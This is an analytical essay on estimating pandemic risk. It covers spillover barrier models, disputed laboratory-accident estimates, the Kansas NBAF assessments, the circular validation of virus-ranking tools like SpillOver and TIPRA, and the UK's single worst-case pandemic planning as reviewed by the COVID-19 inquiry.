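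Newer work simulates pandemics instead of relying on a single curve of past deaths. According to *Global health 2050*, Madhav and colleagues used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics, with separate probabilities for how they start and how they spread. Unlike the curve, such a model can represent a change in farming or medicine, if analysts can estimate how much the change affects each step.

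### Following a virus from animals to people

Most animal viruses never infect a human. *Pathways to zoonotic spillover* (Plowright, Parrish and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a series of barriers. An infected animal has to release the virus, and the virus has to survive until a person does something that brings them into contact with it. The person then has to take in a dose large enough to get past the skin, the mucus and the immune system. Spillover, the infection of a human by an animal's pathogen, happens only if the pathogen passes every barrier.

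A pathogen must get through every barrier to spill over into people, which a fault tree represents as an AND gate. Closing one barrier completely is therefore enough to prevent spillover, even if nobody understands the others. For example, floods in Brazil spread leptospirosis bacteria from rat urine too widely for anyone to clean up, but boots and protective clothing keep the bacteria from getting through people's skin.

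Multiplying average probabilities would still give wrong answers, because the gaps in the barriers have to line up in time. Suppose one animal sheds 10 units of a bacterium every day, another sheds 70 units on one day a week, and infection takes 50 units at once. Both animals shed the same weekly total, but only the second can infect anyone. Similarly, Plowright and colleagues report that among tannery workers who handled goat hair contaminated with anthrax, those exposed to occasional high doses were more likely to die of it than those exposed to frequent low doses.

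An ordinary AND gate also implies that removing a cause can never make things worse, which isn't true of plague. Fleas carry the bacterium from rat to rat and move to people when the rats die, so killing rats during an outbreak could make the human epidemic more severe.

Plowright and colleagues knew of no pathogen for which anyone had measured all the steps. Plowright and one of those colleagues, Peter Hudson, later worked with Eby, Peel and others on a Bayesian network for one part of such a chain, in *Pathogen spillover driven by rapid changes in bat ecology* (2022). They studied Hendra virus, which passes from Australian fruit bats to horses and occasionally from horses to people, and has killed at least 84 horses and four people.

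The bats used to follow the flowering of eucalyptus trees. In a food shortage they would split into small groups and feed in gardens and on farms, then leave when the trees flowered again. As people cleared the forests that flower in winter, the bats began to stay. Eby and colleagues linked six variables: strong El Niño events, food shortages, the founding of new roosts, the land around each roost, winter flowering and the number of spillovers to horses. An El Niño makes a shortage more likely, and shortages coincide with new roosts. Spillover is most likely the following winter if the bats are feeding on farmland and the forests do not flower. Each roost then has a 1.4 to 12.6 percent chance of a spillover, compared with at most 2.6 percent when a mass flowering draws the bats away.

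A network suits this problem because a food shortage weakens two barriers at once. The shortage brings bats closer to horses, and hungry bats seem to shed more virus. An analyst who measured each effect separately and multiplied the averages would underestimate the risk, just as they would if they treated the laboratory's fan and airlock as independent when both shared a power supply.

The network correctly indicated whether each of the 25 years from 1996 to 2020 had a cluster of three or more spillovers. For the years from 2013, Eby and colleagues used only earlier data to make each prediction, except for winter flowering, which they could not forecast. The result is impressive, but only two of those later years, 2013 and 2017, had the dangerous combination of a shortage followed by no winter flowering. Such a model can also go out of date. Shortages before 2003 led to no detected spillovers,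 so a network built on those years alone would have shown no connection between shortages and spillovers.

Few animal viruses have close to 25 years of data. In *A strategy to assess spillover risk of bat SARS-related coronaviruses*, Sánchez, Li and colleagues (2022) had to build their chain from scattered surveys. They started with the 499 million people living in the range of 26 bat species known to carry these viruses. They combined this with the chance that a person has contact with bats, the chance that a person with contact has antibodies, and how long antibodies last. Their median estimate was 66,280 human infections a year.

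The abstract's 95 percent interval of 65,351 to 67,131 infections describes only how precisely the median of the simulations was calculated. Surveillance almost never detects these infections, and the simulated numbers varied widely. The middle half of the simulations ran from 3,250 to about 520,000 infections, and the full range ran from a single infection to 55 million.

A virus that infects people may also be far from able to cause a pandemic. Petrone, Holmes and Harvey (2023), in *Through an ecological lens*, point out that rabies infects about 60,000 people a year but has never been shown to pass from one person to another. Whether a virus can keep spreading among people depends on its basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If R₀ is below 1, outbreaks die out. Plowright and colleagues' barriers do not cover spread between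 people, and tools that rank individual viruses do not assess it well.

If the median of 66,280 infections a year is right, and exactly one such infection in twenty years started a pandemic, the chance per infection would be about one in 1.3 million. That number comes from dividing a count of pandemics by a count of infections, and nobody could have derived it from the biology of the viruses. The estimate of pandemic risk therefore relies on the historical record that the chain was supposed to improve on.

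Petrone and colleagues object to the chain because it puts humans at the end. The virus that causes COVID-19 has passed from people into white-tailed deer, where it could evolve and then infect people again. Neither a fault tree nor a plain Bayesian network can represent such a loop.

### Multiplying laboratory accidents

This chain of events looks easier to quantify because laboratories keep records of accidents. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and gave a rough calculation of the risk for influenza.

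Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance that a laboratory causes a pandemic by multiplying the chance that a worker is infected by the chance that the infected worker starts a global epidemic. For the first, American laboratories working with regulated pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. For the second, they took a range of 5 to 60 percent from simple models. In one such model, a single case starts a lasting epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R₀, which is 33 percent if R₀ is 1.5 and 60 percent if it is 2.5. The resulting chance of causing a pandemic was 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year.

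They then multiplied the chance of a pandemic by the number of deaths it could cause. A pandemic might infect 24 to 38 percent of seven billion people and kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. Their article gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but these inputs produce about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The lower figure is probably an error, because their expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year is consistent with 17 million but not 2 million.

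Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who did research of this kind, used the same records but reached a very different answer. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus, and put the rate of viral infections below one per 70,000 person-years. He then lowered this estimate in several steps to account for the precautions in his own laboratory and the properties of his viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed each of these reductions.

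| Reason for the reduction | Risk multiplied by | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 0.1 | No data support the number |
| Vaccinated workers | 0.35 | Past accident rates already reflect vaccination for many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 0.2 | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Treated workers shed less virus | 0.01 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic than 100 |
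| Quarantine | 0.01 | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 0.5 | The experiments were meant to reveal the threat to people |

Together these reductions lower the risk by a factor of almost three million. Fouchier concluded that an infection with onward spread would occur less than once in 33 billion years in a laboratory with ten workers. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary of the two estimates to show how widely such assessments diverge. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty million at either end of their ranges.

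The starting point already goes beyond the evidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby apply a standard rule that if no events occur in n years, the yearly rate could still be as high as 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that upper limit is 0.15 percent, hardly below the 0.2 percent that Fouchier wanted to replace. In his favour, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that none of the 11 infections recorded at all safety levels spread to another person. But none of those infections was viral, so they provide little evidence about contagious influenza.

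The larger problem is that Fouchier multiplied the effects of safeguards that can fail together, since drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the accident. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and that the virus then spreads as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, except that the chance is halved, as in Fouchier's estimate, because the virus is adapted to ferrets. At the low end of the range, the chance of onward spread is at least 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 percent, or 0.25 percent. Fouchier's corresponding figure is 0.00025 percent, a thousand times lower. His precautions would still reduce the risk, but almost all of the remaining risk would come from unnoticed infections.

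Three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had shown another common cause. In each, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated, so the precautions there could not protect workers in the laboratory that received it. Fouchier was still right that an average over American laboratories may overstate the risk at an unusually careful one. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that an assessment should give some credit for better containment, and left it to impartial assessors to decide how much.

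The government commissioned such an assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which published its risk and benefit analysis in 2016. Gryphon modelled how a laboratory error could lead to an outbreak. It mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones, because it considered the data on human error in laboratories too poor to estimate absolute frequencies reliably. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the analysis nonetheless suggests a 0.002 to 0.1 percent yearly chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. The upper end of this range for the whole country equals the upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a single laboratory.

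*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's estimate to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the research. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. Multiplying by four also assumes that foreign and American laboratories are equally safe, and the top of the range is still fifty times the bottom, as in Gryphon's estimate.

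### A thousandfold change in Kansas

Official assessments of a single building can differ almost as widely. DHS planned to build the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a laboratory for studying animal diseases, in Manhattan, Kansas, which is in cattle country. The diseases included foot-and-mouth, which rarely affects people but spreads so fast among livestock that an outbreak could cost billions of dollars.

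DHS completed a risk assessment in 2010, and Congress required the National Research Council to review it. The Council's committee calculated that the department's own figures implied a nearly 70 percent chance that a release would infect animals outside the laboratory during its 50-year life. The committee also thought the assessment had missed some risks, such as those from the daily cleaning of rooms that housed large animals.

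In 2012 DHS published an updated assessment that put the chance at 0.11 percent. At a constant rate, the first figure corresponds to one such release every 42 years and the second to one every 45,000 years. The estimate fell partly because the engineers had developed the design much further and strengthened the containment. DHS had also redone the analysis with more conventional methods and new estimates of how often people and equipment would fail.

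The Council's second committee agreed that the new design could lower the risk substantially and considered the methods an improvement, but it did not accept DHS's risk estimate. It found the estimates of human error too optimistic and poorly supported, and thought that DHS had underestimated how much virus would be available to escape. It also criticised the treatment of failures that depend on one another. Changes in such assumptions can multiply along a chain of safeguards. If three safeguards in a row each seem ten times more reliable than before, and the analyst treats them as independent, the estimated risk falls a thousandfold. The laboratory did not yet exist, so nobody could check either figure against its accident record.

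## How well do tools that rank animal viruses predict which will infect people?

Researchers can rarely measure every barrier between an animal virus and the first human infection, so some score viruses on traits that experts associate with danger and use the scores to decide which to study further. The best-known tool for wildlife viruses is SpillOver, which a team led from the University of California, Davis, launched in 2021. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the World Health Organization (WHO) have separate tools for influenza.

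### How SpillOver scores a virus

Grange, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) built SpillOver from expert opinion, as they describe in *Ranking the risk of animal-to-human spillover for newly discovered viruses*. They asked 150 experts to rate 50 possible risk factors from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (high risk), and 65 took part. The team weighted each answer by the expert's self-rated knowledge of that factor, from 1 for a novice to 16 for a master. They kept 31 factors, nearly all with an average rating of at least 2.

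Each virus then receives a level from 0 to 5 on each factor, and its total score is

S = Σᵢ wᵢ × lᵢ / 3

where wᵢ is the experts' average rating of a factor and lᵢ is the virus's level. The density of livestock where the virus lives, for example, has a weight of 2.175. A virus from an area with many livestock gets level 5 and earns 3.6 points. If nobody knows the density, the virus gets the middle level, 2.5, and earns 1.8 points. When researchers have found a virus in several places, the riskiest place counts.

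Most of the data came from PREDICT, a US-funded project that tested half a million samples from wild animals. The first ranking covered 887 viruses, including 38 already known to pass from animals to people. Lassa virus came first, with 91 points out of 155. The top 12 were all known human viruses, and Grange and colleagues presented this as "validating the risk assessment".

### The answer among the inputs

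That validation was circular. In *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction*, Budeski and Lipsitch (2025) found that eight of the 31 factors depended partly or wholly on evidence that a virus had already infected people. Four concern whether scientists have detected the virus in a human, whether it passes from animals to people, whether it passes between people and how long human infections last. Two concern whether it has caused an epidemic or a pandemic. The other two measure what share of its viral family infects people or makes them ill. The eight included the three factors that the experts considered most important.

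A doctor could make the same mistake with a score for predicting first heart attacks. If one of the inputs were whether someone had already had a heart attack, people who had would rank highest, but the score might be useless for everyone else.

The eight factors can greatly change a virus's rank. Each is worth at most 5 points, or 2.5 if the answer is unknown, so a virus with the top level on all eight could score up to 20 points more than one for which all eight are unknown. In the 2021 ranking, 20 points separated first place from fiftieth.

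Budeski and Lipsitch recalculated the scores without these eight factors and compared how well each version separated human viruses from the rest. They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen human virus scores higher than a randomly chosen non-human one. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The AUROC was 0.94 with all 31 factors and 0.73 without the eight.

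By a rough calculation, this drop would more than halve the number of human viruses that a laboratory finds. Suppose that the scores of human and non-human viruses follow bell curves of equal width, and that the laboratory studies every virus that scores as high as the top tenth of the non-human ones. With the 2021 numbers, it would study 85 non-human viruses. It would also study about 31 of the 38 human viruses at an AUROC of 0.94, but only about 13 at 0.73, compared with four under random selection.

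The virus that causes COVID-19 is an example of this circularity. It ranked second in 2021, after it had already caused a pandemic, which Grange and colleagues attributed to having little data on its animal hosts. They expected it to rise as scientists studied it more, and by August 2024 it ranked first, although it had not become more likely to make its first jump into people.

Removing the eight factors also replaced eight of the top ten viruses. Budeski and Lipsitch write that eight viruses in the new list, seven coronaviruses and a hantavirus, are not known to have infected people. The right number appears to be seven. Their earlier version, *Focusing Viral Risk Ranking Tool on Prediction* (2024), names all ten, and the only hantavirus is Seoul virus, which infects people and was already in the original top ten. The eighth virus new to the list is a bat strain of coronavirus 229E, which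 also occurs in humans.

### A watchlist or a forecast?

Grange and colleagues wanted SpillOver to be a watchlist that scientists could use to decide where to look first. They wrote that they did not intend it to predict the origins, impact or timing of future pandemics. Including known human viruses is reasonable for a watchlist, since a health ministry has good reason to worry more about Lassa virus than about an obscure bat virus. But the high ranking of known human viruses is then no evidence that the tool can identify the next virus that will infect people.

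The circularity had surprisingly little effect on the part of the watchlist that matters most for new threats. If we take the 2021 ranking and remove every virus already known to pass from animals to people, the first nine that remain include all eight newcomers in Budeski and Lipsitch's list. The eight factors mostly raised human viruses above the others and barely changed the order of the rest. The original validation therefore gave far too much confidence in the list, though the error changed the list itself very little.

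An AUROC of 0.73 is also clearly better than chance, although the true figure for new viruses could be higher or lower. The 0.73 may be too low because Budeski and Lipsitch removed the two factors about viral families. When scientists find a new coronavirus, they already know that several of its relatives infect people, which is legitimate evidence. A fairer version would count the relatives of the virus being ranked but not the virus itself.

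The figure may be too high because other factors can contain the same kind of hindsight. The number of host species and the geographical range were among the remaining factors that best separated human viruses from the rest, and both depend on how hard scientists have looked. Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes (2021), in *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?*, give the example of a virus first described in 2011 that causes severe fever in people. Because of the human cases, researchers tested many animals for it and found it in shrews and birds. By contrast, they have described several shrew hantaviruses only once, with no follow-up. For factors such as livestock density, SpillOver uses the riskiest of a virus's recorded locations, so further searching can raise the virus's score but never lower it.

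The developers do not appear to have published a reply to Budeski and Lipsitch. They had already begun a successor, SpillOver 2.0, with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. According to Think Global Health's *Eyes on Disease X*, participants at a workshop in October 2023 identified 68 candidate risk factors, and the new version will assess the risk of a pandemic as well as of spillover. The project is now called VISTA, and according to UC Davis' *Virus Intelligence & Strategic Threat Assessment (VISTA)*, it scores thousands of virus species with the help of AI. CEPI's *Virus Intelligence & Strategic Threat Assessment* adds that the rankings will help decide which vaccines to develop.

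None of these descriptions mentions the circularity. The new question, whether a virus will cause a pandemic, removes part of it, because an analyst can fairly use the fact that the virus already infects people to answer it. But if past pandemics remain an input, ranking past pandemic viruses at the top still wouldn't show that the tool can predict new ones.

### The viruses nobody has found

Tools can rank only known viruses. Grange and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.67 million undescribed viruses in mammals and birds, up to half of which might be able to infect people. Wille and colleagues cite an estimate of only 40,000 mammalian viruses, 10,000 of them able to infect people. They think the data behind risk models probably cover less than 1 percent of vertebrate viruses.

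The known viruses are also an unrepresentative sample, because scientists began with those that made people, livestock or pets ill. Wille and colleagues found that between 2008 and 2020 the number of known fish viruses grew tenfold, and the share that caused disease fell from about 90 percent to less than 20 percent. A model trained on the 2008 data would have predicted that nearly all fish viruses cause disease. Wille and colleagues worry that many risk models identify the animals that scientists have studied most, and recommend watching for infections where people and animals meet.

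They also criticise SpillOver for ranking one coronavirus, PREDICT CoV-35, 21st in 2021, when the only available sequences were short fragments from a single study. Grange and colleagues justified the high rank by the virus's wide distribution and its presence in bats near hunters and homes. Those are good reasons to study it, but they are weak evidence of whether it can infect a human cell.

Other researchers try to predict human infection from a virus's genome, which is often the first thing they learn about it. Reddy, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *An improved dataset for predicting mammal infecting viruses from genetic sequence information*, tested eight machine-learning models. When the training and test sets contained a similar mix of viral families, the average AUROC was 0.78. It fell to 0.66 on an older split of the data with less overlap. When no family appeared in both sets,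 the models did no better than chance.

| Method | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SpillOver | All 31 factors | 0.94 |
| SpillOver | Without the eight factors that use hindsight | 0.73 |
| Genome models | Similar families in training and test | 0.78 |
| Genome models | Less overlap between families | 0.66 |
| Genome models | No family in both | 0.50 |

The two methods used different sets of viruses, so their figures are not directly comparable. The genome results show that a model's accuracy depends on how closely a new virus resembles known ones. Reddy and colleagues think the next virus to emerge is more likely to come from a family that already infects people or related animals, which would make the easier tests more relevant. The models would still give no useful warning of a virus from an unfamiliar family.

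### Scoring influenza viruses

Influenza tools start with much better data. *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* (Harrington, Kackos and Webby, 2021) reports that experts were concentrating on H5N1 bird flu when a virus from pigs caused the 2009 pandemic. The CDC responded in 2010 with the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT), in which experts score a virus on ten characteristics. In 2016 the WHO introduced its Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment (TIPRA), which it modelled closely on IRAT.

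Both tools produce two scores, one for the likelihood that a virus will start to spread among people and one for the harm it would then do. In TIPRA, experts score each element from 1 to 10, and seven elements contribute to the likelihood. Yamaji, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic risk characterisation of zoonotic influenza A viruses*, report the weights, which depend only on the order of importance. With n elements, the weight of the one in place k is

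wₖ = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)

Past human infections receive the most weight, at 37 percent. Population immunity receives 23 percent, transmission in laboratory animals 16 percent, and the virus's geographical spread the least, at 2 percent.

TIPRA concerns sustained spread between people, the step after human infection, so counting human infections is not circular. But the counts can mislead. Harrington and colleagues point out that H5N1 has infected hundreds of people over more than twenty years and still rarely passes from one person to another.

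A virus has to pass every barrier, as in an AND gate, but adding up the elements also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Suppose a virus scored 10 on every element except transmission in animals, where it scored 1. Its total would be 8.6, which counts as high risk on TIPRA's scale, even though the virus could hardly spread. Budeski and Lipsitch raise the same problem about SpillOver.

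Yamaji and colleagues state that TIPRA is "not a tool for predicting" which type of influenza will cause the next pandemic. Harrington and colleagues report that both TIPRA and IRAT come with this caution, and describe the tools' purpose as setting priorities for research and funding. The caution is sensible, since a score of 7 does not correspond to any probability per year. But when one virus gets a higher likelihood score than another, that ranking could still turn out to be wrong. Yamaji and colleagues found that TIPRA and IRAT assessed six out of seven viruses similarly, which is weak support for either tool because one is modelled on the other.

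### Scoring with only the information available at the time

Budeski and Lipsitch propose a fairer test, in which researchers would score viruses using only what scientists knew at the time of each past spillover, then check whether those that went on to infect people had ranked high. In their 2024 version, they warned that this "may be close to impossible in practice", because researchers would have to reconstruct what scientists knew at many dates. Nobody appears to have done this test for SpillOver.

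The alternative is to freeze today's ranking and wait to see which viruses infect people. The Conversation's *New virus catalogue reveals which pathogens pose the greatest threat* (2026), by a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reports that scientists find two or three viruses a year that are new to humans. If a tenth of those were already in the database, the ranking would get a new test case about once every four years.

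A list from the Edinburgh team comes closer to such a test. It contains a few dozen viruses that can spread between people but had caused only limited outbreaks. Zika, chikungunya, Oropouche, mpox and the Ebola virus behind the 2014 West African epidemic were all on the original list before they caused major epidemics. This is a success, although the article does not report how many major epidemics came from viruses that were not on the list. The task was also easier than SpillOver's, because every virus on the list had already infected people.

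In *Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences*, Mollentze and colleagues (2021) left each coronavirus species out of the training data before predicting whether it could infect people, so the model could not have memorized the answer. The test only partly reproduces a real forecast, because the training data can still include related viruses that scientists discovered later.

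In April 2017, the WHO's experts scored a group of North American pig influenza viruses using only information from before the 2009 pandemic. These viruses had infected six people by February 2009 and supplied six of the pandemic virus's eight gene segments. Their likelihood score, between 5.5 and 6.0, ranks sixth or seventh among the eleven assessments that Yamaji and colleagues list. H7N9 bird flu, which has not caused a pandemic, ranks first with 7.0.

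Yamaji and colleagues call the exercise a proof of principle. It shows that experts can apply the tool to old data, but these viruses ranked in the middle of the table, which would hardly have singled them out in 2009. The experts also knew that a pandemic had followed, which could have led them to score the viruses higher. The low impact scores count in the tool's favour, because the 2009 pandemic was comparatively mild for most age groups.

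H7N9's high score was not necessarily a mistake either. China began vaccinating poultry on a huge scale in September 2017, and human cases then fell sharply. If a warning helps prevent a pandemic, the record shows no pandemic, just as it would after a false alarm.

The score for H5 bird flu became outdated. In June 2021 experts assessed a branch called clade 2.3.4.4b, after seven people in Russia had caught it without becoming ill. They gave it 4.5 for likelihood and 4.2 for impact, the lowest of the eleven on both. The virus reached North America by the end of that year and South America by autumn 2022. It infected mammals on several continents and then spread to American dairy cattle, from which three people had caught it by June 2024. The WHO planned a new assessment.

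No pandemic had followed, so the low score was not a failed pandemic forecast. The virus had also changed, with H5N1 replacing H5N8 as the main type in birds from October 2021. But anyone using the 2021 ranking to allocate research money would have put this branch last, just before it spread to two more continents. An influenza score needs frequent updates, and how useful it is as a warning depends on whether they come before the virus spreads.

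A newer tool, ViTAP, gives the American H5N1 viruses a higher rating. Jones and Beitelshees (2026), in *Trait-based ViTAP assessment of pandemic potential for US avian influenza A (H5N1)*, scored them at 3.28 out of 5, or moderate to high risk. The scale differs from TIPRA's, so the two scores can't be compared to measure how much the danger has grown. The paper also found that traits related to transmission contributed most of the uncertainty, and that the absence of sustained spread between people currently limits the risk. If the score rises only after such spread begins, it can't be used to predict that spread.

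## What happened when the UK planned for a single worst-case pandemic?

Before 2020, the UK's national risk assessment used one severe scenario to represent each kind of danger. It had one scenario for pandemic influenza and another for a new infectious disease resembling SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003. COVID-19 matched neither. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

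### One scenario for each risk

The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, produced the assessments. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, describes two classified documents, one on domestic emergencies over five years and the other on wider threats to national security over twenty. In 2019 the Cabinet Office merged them into the National Security Risk Assessment. It has also published a public version, the National Risk Register, since 2008.

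For each risk, officials wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of what could happen, and estimated its likelihood and impact. The public register placed the scenarios on a grid by likelihood and impact. Officials dropped any scenario below a minimum likelihood, which in 2014 and 2016 was a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening within five years, or about one in 100,000 a year. This rule did not exclude a coronavirus pandemic, which one of the inquiry's expert witnesses called a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

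Officials kept only one scenario for each risk, like an event tree with a single outcome, whereas Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk uses a set of scenarios.

The projected death toll for influenza came from two assumptions in the UK's 2011 pandemic strategy, that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those people would die. This gives the 750,000 deaths in the 2016 assessment if 30 million people fall ill, and the 820,000 deaths in the 2019 assessment if 32.8 million do. The increase therefore seems to reflect a larger population rather than new evidence about influenza.

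Matt Hancock learned of this scenario when he became health secretary in 2018. His first briefing put the likelihood of an influenza pandemic at 3 percent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and gave a worst-case toll of 750,000 deaths. The 3 percent is the chance of any influenza pandemic, and only an exceptionally bad one would kill 750,000 people. Multiplying the two numbers gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year, but the three pandemics killed about 270,000 people in the UK, or 2,700 a year over the century, when the population was smaller.

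The scenario for a new infectious disease was far milder, with 200 deaths and 2,000 other people ill in the 2014 and 2019 assessments. The 2016 assessment gave ranges of 101 to 1,000 deaths and 2,000 to 10,000 other people ill. The health department based the scenario on SARS, which infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774. The scenario was severe for a SARS outbreak, with about a quarter as many cases in the UK alone as SARS had caused worldwide, but a new disease could do more harm than that.

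In 2013 the department's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens said another such disease was likely to emerge, but that it could suggest "no estimate of likelihood or impact" beyond that. The department used figures from the last outbreak instead, which Hallett calls a significant error.

### Between 200 deaths and 820,000

The table compares the two scenarios from 2019 with what happened.

| | Influenza scenario | New-disease scenario | COVID-19 in the UK |
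|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 | More than 225,000 by June 2023 |
| People ill or infected | 32.8 million | 2,000 | 22 million official cases |
| Infection without symptoms | Widespread in past influenza pandemics | Not widespread in SARS | Widespread |
| Countermeasures | Left out of the estimate | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak | Lockdowns, mass testing and vaccines |

The influenza scenario was roughly right about the scale of the danger. Hallett reports that COVID-19 killed between 0.67 and 1.18 percent of the people it infected. If 90 percent of the UK's 67 million people had caught it, between 400,000 and 710,000 would have died at those rates. Hospital beds and mortuaries planned for the scenario's 820,000 deaths would have been enough for COVID-19.

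The scenarios were much more misleading about what a government could do. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. The new-disease scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would be enough. Neither gave officials a reason to build a tracing system for millions of people, since such a system seemed futile against influenza and unnecessary against a disease like SARS. The number of deaths from COVID-19 depended heavily on the response, and preparation is most valuable in such cases.

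Officials had given some thought to infection without symptoms. In February 2016, they simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice and discussed restricting the movement of people without symptoms. But the national scenario relied on SARS, which is easier to trace because most infected people are visibly ill. According to The Independent, Hancock told the inquiry that his "biggest regret" was not overruling scientific advice about transmission as the pandemic emerged. That advice came in 2020, so following it was a separate failure from the choice of scenario.

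### What the scenarios did to planning

Hallett finds that the assessments led officials to treat huge numbers of deaths as inevitable. The 2011 strategy said that containing a new influenza virus abroad or on its arrival in the UK would almost certainly be impossible. It aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as fifteen weeks. It recommended handwashing and staying at home when ill, but did not mention suppression, which means reducing infections enough to reverse the spread. Hancock thought this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger mistake than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus.

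The exercises had the same gap. No UK exercise tested a new disease on the scale of a pandemic, so nobody practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day influenza exercise in October 2016, was set in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, too late to practise stopping it. Exercise Alice included only 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts.

Public Health England, the agency responsible for outbreaks, planned to trace cases in the low hundreds. The health department had begun studying how East Asian countries quarantined people, but by September 2016 it had paused the work to save staff time. The country had to build its testing and tracing systems from scratch during the pandemic.

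Assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it and received only individual health agencies' interim plans, and she is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed. Local planners who relied on the assessments could not have known that the plan might not exist.

Officials also failed to assess the harm that the response might do. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said nobody had thought of asking the whole population to stay at home until China did it. In April 2022 a new government board noted that lockdown had contributed to a 25 percent fall in economic output between February and April 2020. It also noted that the risk assessments still did not cover such measures. An event tree would have needed a branch for the government's response, with its own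 costs and deaths.

It is harder to say how much a wider range of scenarios would have helped, because the UK did not finish preparing even for the pandemic it expected. Of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus, 14 were still incomplete in June 2020, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The health department never assigned the actions from Exercise Alice to anyone. Under the 2011 strategy, planners were already supposed to prepare for many scenarios, "not just the 'reasonable worst case'".

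These failures show that writing down more scenarios is not enough. The choice of scenarios still mattered, because finishing the work on Cygnus would have improved hospitals and social care but would not have created a mass tracing system. South Korea had much of what the UK lacked, but it built this after a real MERS outbreak in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. Its success suggests that the preparations were valuable, but it is only weak evidence that a better risk assessment would have led the UK to make them.

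### Warnings before and after COVID-19

Several people had warned about the method. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, worried that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that a good risk register should encourage thinking about prevention. He made similar points twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, warned that the assessment did not properly capture how one risk can set off or worsen another.

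Ministers came close to fixing the main problem in February 2017. After Exercise Cygnus, a committee chaired by the prime minister, Theresa May, agreed that officials should plan for pandemics with different characteristics and consider more radical ways to control transmission. The board that took on the work left both tasks out of its plan, and the committee never met again.

The Cabinet Office commissioned the first outside review of the whole assessment in January 2021, after COVID-19 had arrived. The Royal Academy of Engineering carried out the review and reported that September. It recommended a range of scenarios for each risk and a study of how risks connect. It also advised the government not to use likelihood as the main basis for setting priorities, because likelihood is hard to estimate with confidence for every risk. The academy wanted impact and the country's ability to respond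 to count for more.

Hallett agrees that likelihood should carry less weight. But the mistake in pandemic planning was to let one pandemic represent all the others, not to misjudge likelihood. Three percent a year was a reasonable figure for a pandemic of some kind, and influenza was at the top of the government's list. Planners still need to consider likelihood, because no country can prepare for everything. Hallett relies on it herself when she argues that the SARS and MERS outbreaks had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. As with Brookings' list of pathways to nuclear war, someone still has to decide which scenarios to fund.

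Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government was slow to act in early 2020 because it focused too much on the chance of the reasonable worst case and too little on what was likely to happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. His complaint differs from Hallett's view but is compatible with it. A government preparing years ahead should consider unlikely disasters, but once an outbreak has begun it needs to know the most likely course as well as the worst one.

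### The case for a single scenario

A single scenario gives everyone the same basis for planning. If a hospital prepares for one number of deaths and the local council's mortuaries prepare for another, their plans may not fit together. One scenario is also easy to explain to a new minister. Hancock's briefing explained it in a few lines.

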